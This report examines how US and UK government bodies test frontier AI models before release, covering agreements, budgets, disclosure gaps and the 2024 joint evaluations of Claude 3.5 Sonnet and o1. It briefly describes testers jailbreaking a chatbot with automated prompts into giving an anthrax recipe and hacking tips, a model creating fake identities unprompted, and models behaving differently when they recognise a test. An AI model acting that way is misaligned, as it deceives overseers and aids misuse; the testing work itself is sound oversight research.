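# Government testing of frontier AI models before release in the US and UK: what has been disclosed and what cannot be verified

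## Who tests frontier models for the two governments, and how a test works

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests these models, often before their developers release them. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the same in the United Kingdom. Both bodies depend on voluntary agreements with developers, who do not need a license from either one to release a model.

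Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before it reaches the public or outside customers. When both bodies test the same model, the usual term is joint testing, even if each runs its own tests.

The main worry behind the work is misuse. A model that writes good software can also help an attacker break into a network, and a model that knows a lot of biology or chemistry might help someone make a weapon. Another is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that many experts take this possibility seriously (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

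Governments want to test models before release because developers otherwise know far more about the models than officials do. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote in May 2026 that the White House hastily set up a task force after Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institute said the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks later. Rishi Sunak, who created UK AISI as prime minister, gave a simpler reason in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026), saying that companies should not "mark their own homework".

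### The two bodies

UK AISI grew out of a government team that started work in mid-2023. Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It had begun pre-deployment testing by early February 2024, according to the institute's list of its own posts. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He did not include loss of control among his examples, but the institute kept working on it.

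UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director; by September 2026 Henry de Zoete held the post. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

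The American body also dates from 2023, when the Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and turned its mandate further towards national security and foreign AI, but Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026), judged that its core function had stayed largely the same. By October 2026 the body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI remains the most familiar of the three names.

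CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the head of NIST was also acting director of CAISI, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. Both the British and American bodies therefore moved closer to the centre of government in 2026, but only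 the British change was a published decision, and the American arrangements are known mostly from unnamed sources.

The American and British bodies have overlapping but different missions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American body's official page, gives it the task of leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page also lists the body as industry's main government contact for testing. Its duties are mixed, since it examines American companies' products and is also charged with guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. UK AISI's mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of advanced AI risks, and to fund and conduct research on remedies. Its listed research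 areas include whether AI systems behave as intended and how people can keep control of systems that do not.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more money than CAISI, though the size of the gap depends on what one counts. In July 2026 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that CAISI had about $15 million for the year and that UK AISI had almost six times as much. The $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, because the government spread the loan over two fiscal years. In June 2026 UK AISI put its own funding at £66 million per financial year. At the exchange rate that The New York Times used in May, that is about $88 million, or 5.9 times the American figure, which is consistent with Transformer's ratio.

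The Associated Press later put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. That ratio also holds if the loan is excluded and the British figure is the UK government's allocation of £240 million for the four years from 2026/27, an average of £60 million a year. The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, so the lower American figure is probably the better one from October 2026 on. Comparing CAISI's $10 million a year with the £360 million that The New York Times gave for UK AISI is misleading, because the British figure is a total and not an annual budget. None of these ratios measures testing alone, because UK AISI also pays for research and grants. UK AISI also has priority access to public supercomputers.

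The funding gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The White House had asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027. The Institute for Progress, which argues for a bigger CAISI, estimated that a limited version running basic evaluations would cost $26 million a year, and that one carrying out all of CAISI's tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan would cost $84 million.

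Transformer's claim that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI is harder to check. DSIT's annual report (2026) gives UK AISI over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. CAISI's official page gives no headcount. If Transformer counted only UK AISI's technical staff, its claim implies that CAISI has about 30 people.

The two bodies' counts of completed tests also don't show which does more. DSIT says UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, while the Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. One model can go through several assessments, and CAISI's work includes Chinese models that anyone could already download.

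### Three questions a test can ask

Reports about government testing often don't distinguish between what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when it acts on its own. Each question needs its own test set-up, and the answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Capability testing measures what a model can do, for instance whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests, interfere with this testing because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Testers therefore prefer a reduced-safeguard model, a version from which the developer or the testers have removed some or all of these protections. A high score on such a version does not mean that an ordinary user could get the same help.

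In safeguard testing, testers restore the model's protections and try to break them. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot for help in making anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such a result shows that a protection failed, but finding out whether the recipe would have worked requires a separate capability test. UK AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so how much effort it took to break a model's safeguards is more informative than the fact that testers broke them.

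In behavioural testing, testers give the model a goal, some tools and freedom to act, then watch what it does without asking it for anything harmful. *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* (Eastern Eye, 2026) described a test in which Anthropic's Mythos created fake identities without being told to. The particular difficulty with this kind of testing is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better, or just differently, than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret.

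Ability and behaviour are easiest to confuse when the subject is loss of control. UK AISI studies how capable models are of copying themselves or evading control, and separately studies how reliably they behave as intended. A model could have the ability to do these things and never use it. The same Eastern Eye article says restrictions are removed to learn what models might do in the wrong hands or with more freedom than intended, which combines a question about misuse with one about behaviour.

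### The course of a test

A typical pre-deployment test begins when the developer gives the testers access to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during development. Depending on the question being tested, the checkpoint has its safeguards in place or some removed. The developer may keep working on the model during the test, so the released version can differ from the one tested. The public normally learns, at most, that a test is under way. In October 2026, Narayan said that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express noted in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the announcement did not specify all the others.

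The American process can be even less public. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models", those that pass a classified threshold of cyber ability, for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

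Next the testers choose tasks, which may be expert questions about biology, short hacking puzzles, or a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Some subjects need help from elsewhere in government. The Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with agencies such as the Department of Energy. Outsiders usually know the categories of task, and they can use Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI made public in 2024. The testers generally keep the most sensitive questions private, because publishing them would spread dangerous material and let developers train their models on the answers.

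The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, and build software around it that lets it work through a long task. They also set a token budget, a cap on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. A model that fails with a small budget and a plain prompt may succeed with a larger budget and a better prompt. The staffing and funding figures matter most here because elicitation takes skilled people and computing time, and too little of either makes a model look weaker than it is. The public sees the set-up only if a published report summarises it.

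The Institute for Progress points out that, besides counting right answers, evaluators have to read through hundreds of pages of a model's working to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. They then compare the result with those of earlier models on the same tasks, because a score on a home-made test means little alone. The public sees these scores only if someone publishes them, which sometimes happens in bulk and much later. UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations.

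The testers give their findings to the developer in private. Xander Davies, who leads the UK AISI team that attacks safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. The developer may retrain the model, tighten a filter and ask for another round of testing, or change nothing. Almost none of this exchange is public. Some of it appears in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release, but the developer decides what to include.

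The developer decides whether to release a model. UK AISI does not approve or ban models, and the framework in the June 2026 order authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026). Two members of the House introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory, but it would assign them to the National Security Agency. Governments do have other powers over models. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in 2026, though Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved. A model's release after a government test does not mean that it passed, because neither UK AISI nor CAISI sets a pass mark that a developer must meet.

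The testers may publish a report at this point or later. UK AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. CAISI has also published assessments, but the administration stopped it from doing so in June 2026.

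## The agreements and what officials say about them

Neither government has published an agreement that sets out how it tests a developer's models. The British government has published three memoranda with developers in full, but they deal mostly with other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. The American agreements and Microsoft's agreement with UK AISI are known only from announcements.

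An outsider judging such an agreement would want to know how long before release the testers get the model and whether they get a version without safeguards. Other useful details are what the testers must keep secret, whether they may publish their findings, and whether the developer can review those findings first, which might let it soften or remove one before anyone else reads it. The table shows how much of this information the public documents contain.

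| Agreement | Full text public? | Binding? | Timing of access | Depth of access | Secrecy and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK governments, April 2024 | No, official summary only | Not stated; worded as intentions | One joint test, on a publicly accessible model | Not stated | Sharing subject to laws and contracts |
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | No | Not stated | Before and after release | "Major new models" | Not stated |
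| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | No | Not stated | "Priority technical access" | Data protection only |
| UK AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Microsoft promises to share lessons |
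| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and new terms for OpenAI and Anthropic, announced May 2026 | No | Not stated | Before and after release | Safeguards "frequently" reduced or removed | Classified testing possible; publication not mentioned |

None of these documents mentions a developer's right to review findings. Unpublished contracts may well contain one.

### The memorandum between the two governments

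The two governments agreed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) briefly summarises the memorandum's "key elements". The two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, look into exchanging staff, and share information across all their activities. Their only measurable aim was to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model, so the summary contains no promise of joint testing before release. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes joint work on tests for the most advanced models in similarly general terms.

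In June 2024 Anthropic gave UK AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release, and UK AISI passed the results to CAISI under the memorandum, according to an Anthropic blog post that MeriTalk quoted.

The two sides agreed to share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts probably matters most, because nothing in the summary overrides a developer's contract that forbids an institute from passing on results. The White House's later *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government has a clause on the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI. The clause covers measurement, standards, a better understanding of the most advanced models and exchanges of staff, but does not mention testing before release.

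### The first American agreements with developers

On 29 August 2024 CAISI announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one "establishes the framework" for CAISI to receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. This wording is clearer about timing than anything in the three published British memoranda, but a framework for receiving access is weaker than a duty to hand over every model. NIST did not define a major model, and access "prior to" release could begin months or only hours beforehand.

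CAISI also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with UK AISI. NIST did not say what the companies had to do with that feedback, and Transformer wrote in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Only the text of the agreements could show whether a company must give notice before it stops cooperating.

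A freedom-of-information request is the obvious way to get the text of the testing agreements, but no copy appears to have been released this way, and no refusal is known. The closest request on record, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024), dates from April 2024 and concerned the institute's consortium of outside organisations. NIST responded with an interim batch of documents. A request for the testing agreements would be harder, since American law lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information.

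### The British memoranda

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first of the British agreements in February 2025. That agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mostly about using AI to improve government services. In a clause about UK AISI, the two sides say they will continue to collaborate on research into the abilities and security risks of AI systems, and work together to reduce the risks.

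The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more loosely worded and contains no terms for testing. Cooperation under it "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, for instance through a new programme for sharing technical information.

Google DeepMind made the firmest commitment of the three companies. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". Even this is ambiguous. Priority could mean access before the public, or only before other researchers. Technical access could mean anything from an ordinary account to a reduced-safeguard model with help from the company's engineers. UK AISI and the company signed a separate research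 memorandum, which UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents as building on existing model testing. It provides for shared data and joint publications, with early work on monitoring models' written reasoning and on AI's economic effects.

All three published texts are voluntary and not legally binding. They also state that they are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, and the Google DeepMind text specifies "existing or future" ones. This is standard legal caution, so it doesn't prove that binding contracts exist. UK AISI tested an Anthropic model eight months before the Anthropic memorandum, and it had begun working with Google DeepMind about two years before the two announced their research partnership, so the published memoranda cannot be what first gave it access. This suggests that any written rules for testing are in other documents. The AI Security Institute's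 *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations".

In March 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with the three companies. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the full details were on the government's website. The texts there contain no measurable deliverables for testing. The one result he claimed was that OpenAI and Anthropic had each addressed dozens of vulnerabilities found through work with UK AISI before releasing their models. He did not name the models or the vulnerabilities, so an outsider would have to look for support in the companies' own accounts.

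Microsoft's May 2026 agreements with CAISI and UK AISI are known from two announcements. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards, but is mostly about research on methods. Microsoft and CAISI will develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, which probe a system for misuse and unexpected behaviour. Microsoft and UK AISI will study how to evaluate dangerous abilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with users in sensitive situations. UK AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes the British agreement in much the same way.

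The American government announced pre-deployment evaluations under its agreement with Microsoft, but Microsoft's post did not mention access before release. This may be only a difference of emphasis, but it leaves outsiders with just the government's word for the most important term.

### The American statement of May 2026

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the fullest official description of American testing so far.

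The new agreements "build on previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing and reflected "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither source gives the date of the new terms or says what changed, so the public wording doesn't show whether CAISI gained earlier access or lost some access.

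NIST then said that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This much-quoted figure is not a count of pre-deployment tests alone, because "such" refers to NIST's previous sentence, which covers evaluation before release, assessment after release and "other research". It is also unclear whether the figure includes CAISI's work on Chinese models such as DeepSeek, whose developers have no announced agreement with CAISI.

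NIST did not name the models or say how many of the evaluations took place before release. It gave no durations, staff numbers or computing budgets, and did not say how often CAISI counted tests of several checkpoints of one model as separate evaluations. It also reported no results, so readers cannot tell whether any of the 40 evaluations found a serious problem, or whether a developer delayed or changed a model because of one.

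If CAISI did all 40 evaluations after the August 2024 agreements, it averaged about two a month. A small staff could keep up that pace by running a standard set of tests on each new model. It would be much harder if every evaluation involved weeks of elicitation. The total is therefore more consistent with a mixture of quick and thorough tests than with 40 thorough ones, but this is a guess based on CAISI's size, and officials have not said so.

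The more informative part, about unreleased models, means that by 5 May CAISI had tested at least two advanced models that the public could not use. This is good evidence of real access before release, but it does not show how much time was left before launch or whether the developers meant to launch those models at all.

NIST said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. This disclosure is important for capability testing, but "frequently" could mean a third of evaluations or nearly all of them, and the description covers both a model with one filter switched off and a very different one with no safeguards. NIST did not say which companies provide such versions.

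The agreements "support testing in classified environments", so such testing is possible, but NIST did not say that any had taken place. Officials from other agencies may join the evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. NIST put its membership at more than 10 agencies as of May 2026. Their involvement makes it likely that the most serious findings will stay inside government.

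The British count of over 30 models has similar gaps. Narayan gave it to Parliament in October 2025 without saying how many of the tests came before release, and he repeated it in a 2026 answer. UK AISI had presumably kept testing, so by then the figure was probably an outdated minimum.

### The deleted announcement

The American statement was online for less than a week. On 11 May 2026 a Reuters reporter found that the link to the Commerce Department's announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general website (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Spokespeople for the department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions. In July Transformer wrote that the department had still given no explanation. There is no sign that the page has returned. The wording survives because people saved copies and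 NIST had also sent it out in an email bulletin, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The deletion came during a dispute over who should test AI models. In the Washington Post article *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku described an administration sharply split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* lists the deletion among the signs of a three-way fight between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials friendly to industry. The connection is plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it, and a more ordinary explanation, such as premature posting, would also fit the facts.

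Removing the page did not end the agreements. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the administration added another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies made commitments on safety practices.

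### What British ministers will confirm

The British government has given the clearest refusals to disclose. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI its Gemini 3 model before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan answered that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that UK AISI aims to publish results where it can. Narayan (2026) repeated the refusal in March when asked about UK AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model.

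Narayan was more forthcoming in July, in evidence recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI give UK AISI access to their closed models before deployment, and that UK AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" among their recent releases. He did not mention xAI or Meta. Ministers name companies on some occasions and decline to on others, so their silence about a model is weak evidence that UK AISI has not tested it.

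At the same hearing, committee member Charlie Maynard questioned the quality of the access. He said that UK AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results from a "compressed testing window" for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that UK AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the developers' safety documents and offered the committee more detail. This did not really answer Maynard's complaint that the tests were rushed or incomplete. Narayan later said that Britain gets "a first look at the models well before deployment", but he gave no number of days for any model.

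Official statements are strong evidence that access exists, because both governments describe it, companies have confirmed parts of it, and a developer could easily contradict a false claim. The statements do little to show that the access was early or deep enough, since officials describe its timing and depth in words such as "priority", "frequently" and "well before", which outsiders cannot check.

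Outsiders also cannot assume that access will continue. Narayan told the committee that Britain's ability to examine these models was "very tenuous" and depended on the institute's skill, not on law. Less than two months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, reportedly without giving UK AISI access first (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

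## The joint technical reports of 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

Two technical reports from late 2024 give the fullest public account of CAISI (then called US AISI) and UK AISI testing the same model before its release. One covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other covers OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The reports are still useful because they list the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. For one set of tests, they also give the result on every task, so an outsider can redo the arithmetic.

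Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published their findings four weeks later, on 19 November, in the technical report and a shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the two institutes published the technical report and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* 13 days later, on 18 December. Both developers saw findings before release, but none had been published when either model came out. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Claude mentions the joint testing but gives none of its results.

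### What "joint" meant

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes ran what they called "separate but complementary tests". Each chose and ran its own tasks and reported the scores in its own chapters. The news service MLex described the testing as parallel and put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024).

| Domain | CAISI | UK AISI |
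|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions | Findings not published |
| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | 9 machine-learning tasks | 14 groups of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Harmful requests, with four attacks | Harmful requests and tasks, with several attacks |

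The two bodies shared a basic test design, CAISI ran some of its tests on UK AISI's Inspect software, and UK AISI had developed or modified two of the four attacks that CAISI used on Claude's safeguards. Even so, neither body's results can be used to verify the other's. For example, UK AISI used different hacking challenges, so its scores would not have revealed a mistake in CAISI's hacking tests.

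A pilot from the same autumn was closer to joint testing in the ordinary sense. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released, and their experts met weekly to coordinate, according to NIST. The participants wanted to learn how to run tests jointly, and they knew that some of the benchmarks were too easy to produce interesting scores.

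Biology is the only domain in which the reports include results from just one body. UK AISI tested both models but wrote each time that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time", without giving a reason. Because it withheld the findings for both models, their absence is no sign that either result was alarming.

### How the tests ran

Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, using software that let it act on a computer. At each step, the software sent the model the task, a description of its tools and a record of everything so far. The model replied with a proposed action, which the software carried out in an isolated environment, and the result went into the next prompt. This continued until the model submitted an answer or ran out of steps. The tools varied by domain and included a command line, Python, a file editor and, for hacking tasks, Ghidra, which turns compiled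 programs back into readable code.

Before the main tests, staff ran practice tasks, checked the results for faults in the set-up and adjusted the prompts. For o1 they did this twice, because problems remained after the first full run.

The testers compared each new model with models that were already public. For Claude, these were its June 2024 predecessor (also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet), OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview. The o1 report added the upgraded Claude to the list. For the Claude report, the testers had tuned their set-up specifically to the two Claude models, so a small lead for Claude over an OpenAI model may come from the tuning.

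The reports repeatedly use two measures, Pass@1 and Pass@10. When a model attempts each task ten times, Pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over all tasks, and Pass@10 is the share of tasks the model solves at least once. Pass@10 is never lower than Pass@1, and it is much higher when a model succeeds only occasionally.

The reports express uncertainty as a standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by roughly the square root of the number of tasks. The true average will often lie more than one standard error from the measured one. The table lists the main scores outside biology and safeguards, with standard errors where the reports include them.

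| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI cyber, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8 | 35% ± 8 |
| UK AISI cyber, non-expert level, Pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI cyber, apprentice level, Pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| CAISI AI development, average score | 57% ± 7 | 46% or 48% | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
| UK AISI software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
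| UK AISI machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| UK AISI general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Where a cell has two figures, the report contradicts itself.

### Biology

CAISI used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The largest of these has 600 questions on reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and the smallest has 33 on planning the cloning of DNA molecules. The other three cover laboratory protocols, figures and tables. Human experts with PhD-level training had also answered LAB-Bench questions, so CAISI could compare the models with people. The experts could use software for the sequence and cloning questions, so CAISI gave the models Python and some standard biology packages for the same questions.

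With these tools, the upgraded Claude did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on tables, and clearly worse in the other three categories. Without the tools, it did much worse than the experts on sequences too. So the testers' decision to supply a Python interpreter determined whether the model looked better or worse than an expert on sequences. The biology scores appear only as bars in charts, so readers cannot get exact figures.

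o1 scored below the experts in every category except tables. But CAISI also tried asking o1 each cloning question 20 times and taking its most frequent answer, and by that method o1 matched the experts. CAISI did not repeat this for the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. It remains unknown whether o1 would have caught up there as well.

The o1 report also describes an experiment with 200 of the sequence questions. CAISI suspected that models were getting some questions right by eliminating wrong options, so it removed the answer choices. Scores generally fell, but many of o1's new mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 when the correct length was 379, and a person checking the work might have accepted or quickly fixed them.

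CAISI tested ordinary research skills that a weapons project would also need and left out questions about weapons themselves, so these tests don't directly measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI wrote in the o1 report that it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities might translate to real-world risks, and that studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would be better evidence.

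### Cyber

CAISI's hacking test was Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four professional competitions. To solve a challenge, the contestant has to break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The collection records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge and could send up to 100 messages per attempt.

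Readers can recalculate the upgraded Claude's headline score from the table of individual results. Claude solved eight of the 40 challenges on all ten attempts, and five others on nine, seven, four, four and two attempts. It never solved the remaining 27. It therefore solved 13 challenges at least once, a Pass@10 of 32.5%. It succeeded on 106 of 400 attempts (80 on the eight challenges it always solved and 26 on the other five), a Pass@1 of 26.5% with a standard error of 6.6 points.

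The best comparison model solved 14 challenges, a Pass@10 of 35%, so the headline difference is one challenge. The order is reversed on Pass@1, where the upgraded Claude scored 26.5%, o1-preview 25.8% and the June version of Claude 25.3%. CAISI rightly treated these differences as smaller than the measurement error.

Claude was almost certain to solve some challenges and apparently unable to solve most, so its score of 32.5% was not its chance of solving any given challenge. For each of the eight challenges that Claude always solved, the first human team to solve it had needed 20 minutes or less. For the hardest one that Claude ever solved, the first team had needed 75 minutes. The same model would have scored higher if Cybench had contained more easy challenges.

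The score also doesn't measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, since competition puzzles have planted weaknesses and a known solution. Pass@10 is more relevant for an attacker who can retry freely and can tell when an attempt has worked, while Pass@1 is more relevant for one who would be caught after a failed attempt. The standard error covers only the variation that comes from which challenges were in the set. The o1 report says it does not reflect how results might change with a different agent design.

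o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had. Going by the standard errors alone, 45% against 35% is not a decisive lead. However, the models attempted the same challenges, and o1 gained four on the best comparison models without losing any. This is better evidence of a real improvement than the error bars suggest, though it still rests on four puzzles.

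The limit of 100 messages may have held o1 back, since it kept solving challenges after the other models had levelled off. Halving the limit would have lowered the upgraded Claude's score by less than one percentage point, so the later messages added little for Claude. For the o1 report, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read records of the models' work and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were, but the report does not include their views.

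UK AISI used 47 similar challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 private. Reviewers rated the skill each challenge required on a scale that runs up to the hackers of a well-resourced state. Most challenges were at the two lowest working levels, "technical non-expert" and "cybersecurity apprentice" (someone with one to three years of professional experience), and none was at the two state levels. The test could therefore show that a model was weak, but could not measure the upper limit of a strong model's ability.

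The upgraded Claude solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges and 36% of the 14 apprentice ones, compared with 82% and 29% for the June version. The apprentice scores again differ by one challenge, five against four, and the standard error would be about 13 points. Claude did slightly worse on private challenges than on public ones. This could mean it had seen some of the public answers, but UK AISI thought the numbers too small and the two sets too different to be sure.

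UK AISI also looked at how much human help Claude needed on three challenges, a method that the o1 report does not use. In one, Claude failed to write a working exploit even after a tester gave it the correct strategy and part of the code. In another, it found all the devices on a network and made a correct plan but could not carry it out. These observations may be more informative than the percentages because they show where the model got stuck.

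o1's apprentice score is uncertain for a more mundane reason. The report's opening summary gives 46%, level with the upgraded Claude, while the detailed chapter and the online summary give 36%. The detailed chapter also counts 13 apprentice challenges, and no whole number of challenges out of 13 comes to 36%. Five out of 14 does, so the testers may have mixed up two versions of the challenge set.

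### Software and AI development

CAISI tested the upgraded Claude on nine of the 13 tasks in MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model, such as one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. CAISI scored each result from 0%, the starting point, to 100%, usually the best result that any human had submitted to a public leaderboard. The upgraded Claude averaged 57%. The best comparison model averaged 48% according to the report's summary, but 46% according to its table of results. CAISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June version.

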